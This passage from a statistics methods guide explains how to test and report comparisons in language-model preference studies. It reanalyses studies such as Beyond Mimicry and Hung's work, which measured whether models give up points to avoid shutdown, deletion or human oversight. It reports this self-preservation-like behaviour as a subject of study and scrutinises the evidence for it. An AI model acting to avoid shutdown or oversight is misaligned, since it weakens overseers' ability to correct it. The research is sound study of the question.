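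Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a model compressed to save memory performs as well as the original. None declared a margin in advance. Singh also tested two versions of the same model, compressed by different methods, on 1,000 math problems. On 17.66% of the problems one version was right and the other wrong, but these disagreements nearly cancelled out, so accuracy differed by only 0.58 percentage points. Two models could likewise choose an option equally often but on different prompts, so a researcher needs to say whether "equivalent" refers to overall shares or individual choices.

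Showing equivalence within 2 points with 80% power would take about 3,781 problems. Singh calculates 2,730, but that number gives a power of about 60%, because both one-sided tests have to succeed and the formula accounts for the chance of failure in only one. Across the 1,707 comparisons in Singh's collection, matching the answers by problem cut the typical number of problems needed to about a quarter of what separate samples would need.

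**Choosing the margin.** The margin can determine the conclusion. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares the prediction error of ten pairs of model designs and finds five pairs equivalent at a margin of 0.02 and all ten at 0.03. Researchers should therefore fix the margin beforehand and explain their choice. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of 5 percentage points for eight similar models because another group of models differed from them by 30 to 48 points. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) also uses a margin of 5 points, but it acknowledges that an effect of that size would support a rival explanation, so the test could not rule that explanation out.

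Even if the researcher did not choose a margin in advance, the data can still rule out differences larger than some limit. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports such limits but does not call them proof of equivalence, and it treats a result as inconclusive when the limit is too large to be useful.

Two models can be called equivalent on all three options only if every option passes the test. This requires no correction for multiple tests, because the claim fails if any option fails, but it does require more answers than a test of one option would.

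### What effects could *Beyond Mimicry* detect?

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) tested whether models would give up points in a game to avoid a penalty on themselves. The model chose 1, 2 or 3, received that many points, and was told to maximize its points. In five categories of prompt, choosing 3 also brought a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion or human oversight, at an intensity from 0 to 10. In the sixth, choosing 2 brought free time. The researchers collected 50 answers at each of the 11 intensities, or 550 for each combination of model and category. They tested eight models (the text sometimes says seven), which makes 48 combinations and 26,400 answers.

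They used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of choosing 3 changed with intensity. They classified 26 of the 48 combinations (54.2%) as "no trade-off" and described them as showing no detectable preference structure. If a model chose 3 about half the time, 550 independent answers would give 80% power to detect a steady change from about 41% to 59% over the full range of intensities. The study could therefore detect moderate effects of this kind, but the 26 combinations include several different results.

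In 14 of them, the model either always chose 3 or never did. These null results are informative because, if the answers were independent, we can be 95% confident that the model would depart from its usual choice less than 5.8% of the time at any one intensity of that prompt. But a model that always takes the most points is behaving consistently, and may just be following the instruction to maximize them. The result shows no trade-off at these stakes, although the model could still have a preference structure.

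Another of the 26 was statistically significant. GPT-5 became less likely to choose 3 as the threatened reduction in its computing power increased (p = 0.004), but its share changed by only 6 percentage points. The paper labels Claude Opus 4.1's response to oversight "minimal change" even though its share differed by 48 points between two intensities. The paper's definition of minimal change excludes a difference that large, so the label, the figure or both must be wrong.

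The remaining nonsignificant slopes vary in precision. GPT-5's slope was −0.31 for oversight (p = 0.40) and −0.20 for restrictions on its capabilities (p = 0.00002). The p-values imply standard errors of about 0.37 and 0.05, so a true oversight slope smaller than about 0.7 in size would go undetected more than half the time. GPT-5 chose option 3 in all but one of the 550 oversight answers. The threat of oversight therefore almost never changed its choice in that prompt, but the answers vary too little to estimate a slope.

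Mikaelson and colleagues then told the models that this was the final round, to test whether the models had been protecting their ability to earn points later. This time they collected only ten answers at each intensity. GPT-5's slope for capability restrictions went from −0.20 to −0.16 and was no longer significant (p = 0.15). They interpret this as evidence that concern about future performance had caused the original response. But the two slopes do not differ significantly (p ≈ 0.7), and with so few answers, the second result would have been non-significant more than half the time even if the slope had stayed at −0.20.

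Each category also had only one wording. The capability-restriction prompt describes its scale as running from "no shutdown time" to "the longest shutdown imaginable", wording apparently copied from the shutdown prompt. Each model gave all 550 of its answers in that category to this prompt, so more repeats could not show whether it was responding to lost capabilities or to shutdown. The researchers could have checked how much the wording mattered with the same number of calls by using ten wordings and repeating each five times at every intensity.

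## How should significance be reported?

Readers can see the problems in *Beyond Mimicry* because Mikaelson and colleagues published their prompts, slopes, p-values and sample sizes. Many papers report much less. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched the proceedings of six leading conferences up to 2024 and had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Bean and colleagues elsewhere describe this share as papers with "any statistical testing", but it may include papers that reported only error bars, so the share with a significance test may be lower. The review leaves out company reports and everything published since 2024, and most of the benchmarks measure ability, so the figure may not hold for current research on preferences.

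### What does a reader need to check a result?

A reader needs enough information to recalculate the test and judge whether its assumptions hold. The figures in this table come from the examples in earlier sections.

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The full count table | Readers can recalculate the test or try another one. Percentages alone hide the sample size: the main example's shares give p = 0.043 with 50 answers per model and p = 0.0006 with 100. |
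| The exact test and its variant | Four tests of the same ten answers gave p-values from 0.0098 to 0.053. |
| The statistic, degrees of freedom and p-value | Together they expose mistakes, such as counting an option that no model chose. |
| An effect size with an interval | A p-value does not measure the size of a difference. |
| The unit of analysis, with the numbers of prompts and repeats | The main example's counts gave p-values from 0.011 to 0.29 under different kinds of clustering. |
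| The family of tests and the correction | The smallest pairwise p-value in the main example rises from 0.017 to 0.052. |
| Refusals and unusable answers for each model | Ten refusals would lower Model A's share for option 1 from 60% to 50%. |
| Model versions, means of access and dates | The same model behaved differently through two interfaces, and providers can update a model without notice. |
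| Temperature and other sampling settings | A temperature of 0 can turn a 60% preference into a 100% one. |
| Exact prompts and the order of the options | New labels for the options have reversed models' apparent preferences. |

Most of these items also appear in Lin's checklist for psychological research on language models, which adds the raw replies and the code. Lin recommends using an API, a direct connection for programs, instead of a chat website, which may not let researchers fix the model version and may add remembered information to the prompt. Researchers should also say whether their software caches replies, because if it does, 50 "repeats" could be one stored answer returned 50 times. In July 2026, Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues published *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, which a large group of researchers agreed on.

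### Writing up the main example

Suppose all 150 answers in the main example came from one prompt. A common way to report the result would be:

> A chi-square test confirmed that the models have significantly different ethical preferences (p < 0.05). Model A was significantly more honest than Model C (p < 0.05), while Models B and C did not differ.

A better version, with invented details of the procedure, would be:

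> Three models each answered one prompt about an underbilled invoice 50 times, in separate sessions, through their developers' APIs on 1–3 September 2026 (temperature 1.0, option order rotated; the appendix gives the prompt and model versions). All 150 replies were usable. The models' choices differed significantly (Pearson chi-square test of homogeneity, χ² = 9.87, 4 degrees of freedom, p = 0.043; bias-corrected Cramér's V = 0.14, 95% interval 0 to 0.27). Model A told the supplier in 30 answers (60%, 95% Wilson interval 46% to 72%), Model B in 20 (40%, 28% to 54%) and Model C in 16 (32%, 21% to 46%). None of the three planned pairwise tests was significant after Holm's correction (smallest adjusted p = 0.052, for A and C). Model B told the supplier 8 percentage points more often than Model C, but this comparison was inconclusive (95% interval −11 to 27 points). These results apply only to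 this prompt.

The count table should accompany the text, since the paragraph gives counts for only one option.

The first version uses "confirmed" for a result that one different answer could have made nonsignificant. The exact p-value shows readers how close the result was to the threshold, which "p < 0.05" does not. The second version also replaces "ethical preferences" and "honest" with what the models did. A model might tell the supplier out of honesty or because it is following a learned rule about invoices, and the test cannot distinguish the two.

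The claim about Models A and C used an uncorrected p-value of 0.017, which is acceptable only if the researcher had planned to use the less strict rule for three models. The second write-up is based on a plan to use Holm's procedure. The two plans lead to different conclusions, so readers need to know which one the researcher chose and when. The interval for the gap between Models B and C shows why the first write-up should not describe them with the words "did not differ".

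The 95% interval for V starts at 0 even though the omnibus test is significant, because the interval allows 2.5% error at each end while the chi-square test allows all 5% at one end. A 90% interval, which allows 5% at each end, would start at about 0.02.

A rank correlation needs different details. "Models A and B agreed strongly (ρ = 0.87)" is correct for the main example but misleading, because a reader cannot tell that the researcher ranked only three options. If the researcher instead ranks the ten prompts in the earlier breakdown by how often each model told the supplier, the report could be:

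> Across ten prompts, the rates at which Models A and B told the supplier had a Spearman correlation of 0.57 (average ranks for ties; 95% interval −0.11 to 0.89; exact two-sided permutation test, p = 0.10). Each rate came from five repeats.

This sentence states which items were ranked, how many there were and how ties were treated. It also gives the number of repeats, because rates from only five answers make the ranking noisy. Naming the exact test matters too, because the t approximation would give a p-value of about 0.085.

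### What do the error bars show?

Charts often show a bar above and below each result without saying what it means. For Model A's 60%, the bar could show any of three things:

- The standard deviation of single answers, scored 1 for option 1 and 0 otherwise, is 49 percentage points. It describes how much the answers vary and does not shrink as the sample grows.
- One standard error on each side gives a bar from 53% to 67%. In large samples, such bars contain the true value about 68% of the time.
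- The usual 95% confidence interval runs from 46% to 74%.

The choice of error bar changes how the comparison looks. Model B's bar runs from 33% to 47% with standard errors and from 26% to 54% with 95% intervals. There is a clear gap between the two models' bars with standard errors, but the bars overlap with 95% intervals. Both versions show the same data, in which the difference is only just significant (p = 0.046).

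Arawjo, in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, argues that readers treat bars of one standard error as near-certain limits. He finds that most AI companies that show error bars either use standard errors or do not label them clearly. Readers who look for a gap between 95% intervals can err in the opposite direction and miss many significant differences, because the p-value for the difference is already about 0.006 when two intervals just touch. If the comparison between two models is the main result, the chart should show an interval for the difference.

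The label for error bars should also name the source of the variation they show. The conference checklist in the paper by Blumer and colleagues includes this, along with the method of calculation and its assumptions. In a preference study, readers need to know whether the error bars reflect only repeats of the same prompts or also the variation between prompts.

### Planned and exploratory tests

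A researcher fully specifies a planned test before seeing the data, including the prompts, options, exclusions and correction. An exploratory test follows a pattern that the researcher noticed in the data. Exploratory tests are useful for finding questions to study, but their p-values are hard to interpret because nobody knows how many other patterns would have prompted a test.

Suppose two models choose alike, and a researcher compares them on five prompts with independent tests. The chance that at least one p-value is 0.05 or lower is 23%. If the researcher publishes only that prompt, the false positive rate appears to be 5%. Decisions about merging options and excluding replies create the same problem. Merging options in the main example gave p-values from 0.015 to 0.21, and dropping hedged replies as "unusable" could change them further. Kosch (2025), in *Prompt-Hacking*, compares adjusting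 prompts until a model gives the desired output to p-hacking, the practice of varying an analysis until the result is significant. Researchers can do either without meaning to deceive, since each choice can seem reasonable.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much such choices can change the conclusions when language models classify text. They repeated 37 classification tasks from published social science with 18 models and several prompts, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. For 94.4% of the hypotheses that showed no effect with the original labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant effect. Even without deliberate selection, the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and the error rate approached 70% when the p-value was near 0.05. In any preference study where a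 second model sorts free-text replies into options, the researcher should therefore settle on the classifier and its prompt before comparing the models.

A paper can report both primary and exploratory tests if it separates them. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) lists its primary tests and controls their false discovery rate with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. It labels the remaining tests exploratory and gives their unadjusted p-values. *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025) recommends summarizing the other models, prompts and settings the researchers tried, so that readers can judge how much searching came before the published result.

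Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before collecting data. It works less well in studies of language models than in studies of people, because a researcher can run the whole experiment privately in an afternoon and register the plan afterwards. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) therefore proposes registering the plan and then running it on the first suitable model released later. Researchers using the paper's template specify the prompts, sampling settings, what counts as a usable answer, exclusions, tests and rules for choosing the new model.

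Thomas and colleagues tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on two tasks with known answers. In one task, models compared food diaries from two consecutive days, and the second day had fewer calories about half the time. They counted a combination as successful p-hacking if a model chose the second day in at least 53% of its usable answers. This happened 44 times, and in 32 of those cases (72.7%) the next model stayed below 53%.

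That is weaker evidence for the method than it appears. A fair coin gives at least 53 heads in 100 tosses about 31% of the time. Of all 184 usable results in the task, 140 (76%) were below 53%, so the next model was about as likely to stay below the threshold after a "hack" as at any other time. Most of the 44 cases were probably chance results, and testing on new diaries might have shown this without a new model. The other task had a similar rate, 17 of 23 cases.

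The proposal suits studies that use a model as a tool, such as a classifier. When the model itself is the subject, testing its successor cannot confirm a claim about it. The researcher can instead write new prompts or set some aside, register the plan, and run the planned tests only on those prompts.

### What can software decide?

Chandrahas's evalci, the Python library used in the earlier reanalysis of nine models' test scores, automates much of the calculation. It takes a table whose rows each give an item, a model, a score and, optionally, a repeat number. It can calculate Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals, resample whole clusters and estimate sample sizes. To compare models, it can run matched permutation tests and McNemar's test, and correct all pairwise comparisons with Holm's or the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. It then prints a sentence with the difference, its interval, the test,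 the p-value and the number of items.

The library also switches between variants of some tests. For example, it uses the exact version of McNemar's test when two models disagree on fewer than 25 items.

Because evalci takes one score for each answer, it has no chi-square test for several options and no rank correlation. A researcher could score one option as 1 and the rest as 0, but this merges the rest into one category. The researcher must also decide which answers form a cluster and whether a refusal counts as 0 or as missing. The correction for multiple tests covers every pair of models in the table, but not the prompts that the researcher tried and left out. Chandrahas warns that evalci cannot correct for scores obtained under different procedures.

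### Three claims about the same data

Independent repeats and a chi-square test can support the claim that the models chose differently on the prompts tested. This claim applies to the exact versions, settings and dates in the study, and it is often all that the data can support.

**They would choose differently on other prompts of this kind.** This claim assumes that the prompts are a sample from a wider population. Miller likewise treats test questions as draws from an unseen "super-population". NIST, the US standards institute, warns in a 2026 report that common analyses of benchmarks can conflate different notions of a system's performance. In the earlier breakdown of ten prompts, the p-value for Models A and B rose from 0.042 for the first claim to 0.090 for this one.

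The researcher also has to say what population the scenarios represent. Ten wordings of the invoice scenario may represent other wordings of it, but they do not represent billing errors in general, let alone honesty at work. Random sampling from a defined set of scenarios would give a claim about the population a sound basis, but only 17.1% of the benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues used any random sampling.

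The claim that the models have different preferences needs evidence that the result does not depend on how the questions are asked. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains the usual standard. Different measures of the same thing should agree (convergent validity), and the pattern of agreement should distinguish them from measures of other things (discriminant validity).

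### Do different ways of asking agree?

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, tested the first part of this standard. He asked eight models about the same 15 outcomes, including shutdown, losing memory between conversations, and being able to leave a distressing conversation. He used five question formats, or instruments:

- choosing between two outcomes
- predicting that choice
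- choosing whether to keep collecting points as the intensity of an outcome rises, with the intensity given in numbers
- the same task with the intensity described in words
- stating how much of one outcome is worth a given amount of another

The numerical version used prompts from *Beyond Mimicry*. Each format had five repeats, and the study collected 11,400 replies with these formats.

Hung then divided the variation in the scores into parts. The part due to differences between models' rankings that stayed the same across formats had a variance of 0.0279. The part due to differences that changed with the format had a variance of 0.1963, or 87.6% of the two combined. To check whether noise could explain this share, Hung simulated 200 studies in which the format had no effect. The share in those studies averaged 27.8% and never exceeded 44.2%. In the real data, it stayed between 77.7% and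 93.4% when he removed any one format, any one model, or four outcomes that were difficult to grade by intensity.

The same variances show how well a study would measure the differences between models. With *k* formats and *r* repeats, the generalisability coefficient, a measure of reliability from 0 to 1, is

0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/*k* + 0.3279/(*k* × *r*))

where 0.3279 is the variance between repeats. The coefficient is 0.348 for Hung's five formats and five repeats, and 0.051 for one format and one repeat. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats with five repeats each. With one format, even unlimited repeats could not raise it above about 0.12.

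These figures concern only differences between models, so they leave out any preference that all the models share, such as a preference for free time over deletion. Hung's statement that a single-format study reproduces "about a twentieth" of a model's profile is therefore too pessimistic about the profile as a whole. If the variance that the models share is included, about 30% of the variation in one model's average scores would carry over to another format, which is still low.

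Hung also averaged the scores over the models and compared the formats. Scores from choosing between outcomes correlated at 0.99 with scores from predicting that choice, and the two intensity formats correlated at 0.86. But the scores from choosing between outcomes correlated at only 0.01 with the numerical intensity format and −0.29 with the verbal one. With 15 outcomes, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.01 runs from about −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship remains possible. Hung had predicted that all the correlations would be positive and reports that the prediction failed. He acknowledges that a wording mistake in the verbal format could have caused the negative values.

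Differences in how models scored human oversight were largely consistent across formats, with a coefficient of 0.894. But for weight deletion, reduced computing power, memory and leaving a distressing conversation, Hung could not distinguish any consistent difference between models from noise. This does not mean that the models were indifferent to those outcomes.

The variance estimates come from only five models. Hung excluded Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 3.1 70B and a Llama-based model called Hermes because too many of their scores were missing. Claude refused 18.4% of its scored questions. The results may therefore differ for models that often refuse. Refusals also depended on the format. When the question asked for an exchange rate, 71.9% of replies were usable, compared with 92.3% for the verbal intensity format.

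Hung recommends naming the instrument in any claim about a preference. In the main example, this means writing that Model A "chose to tell the supplier more often than Model C when offered three fixed options". A claim that Model A prefers openness with suppliers would need similar results from other formats, such as letting each model handle the email itself and recording what it sends.
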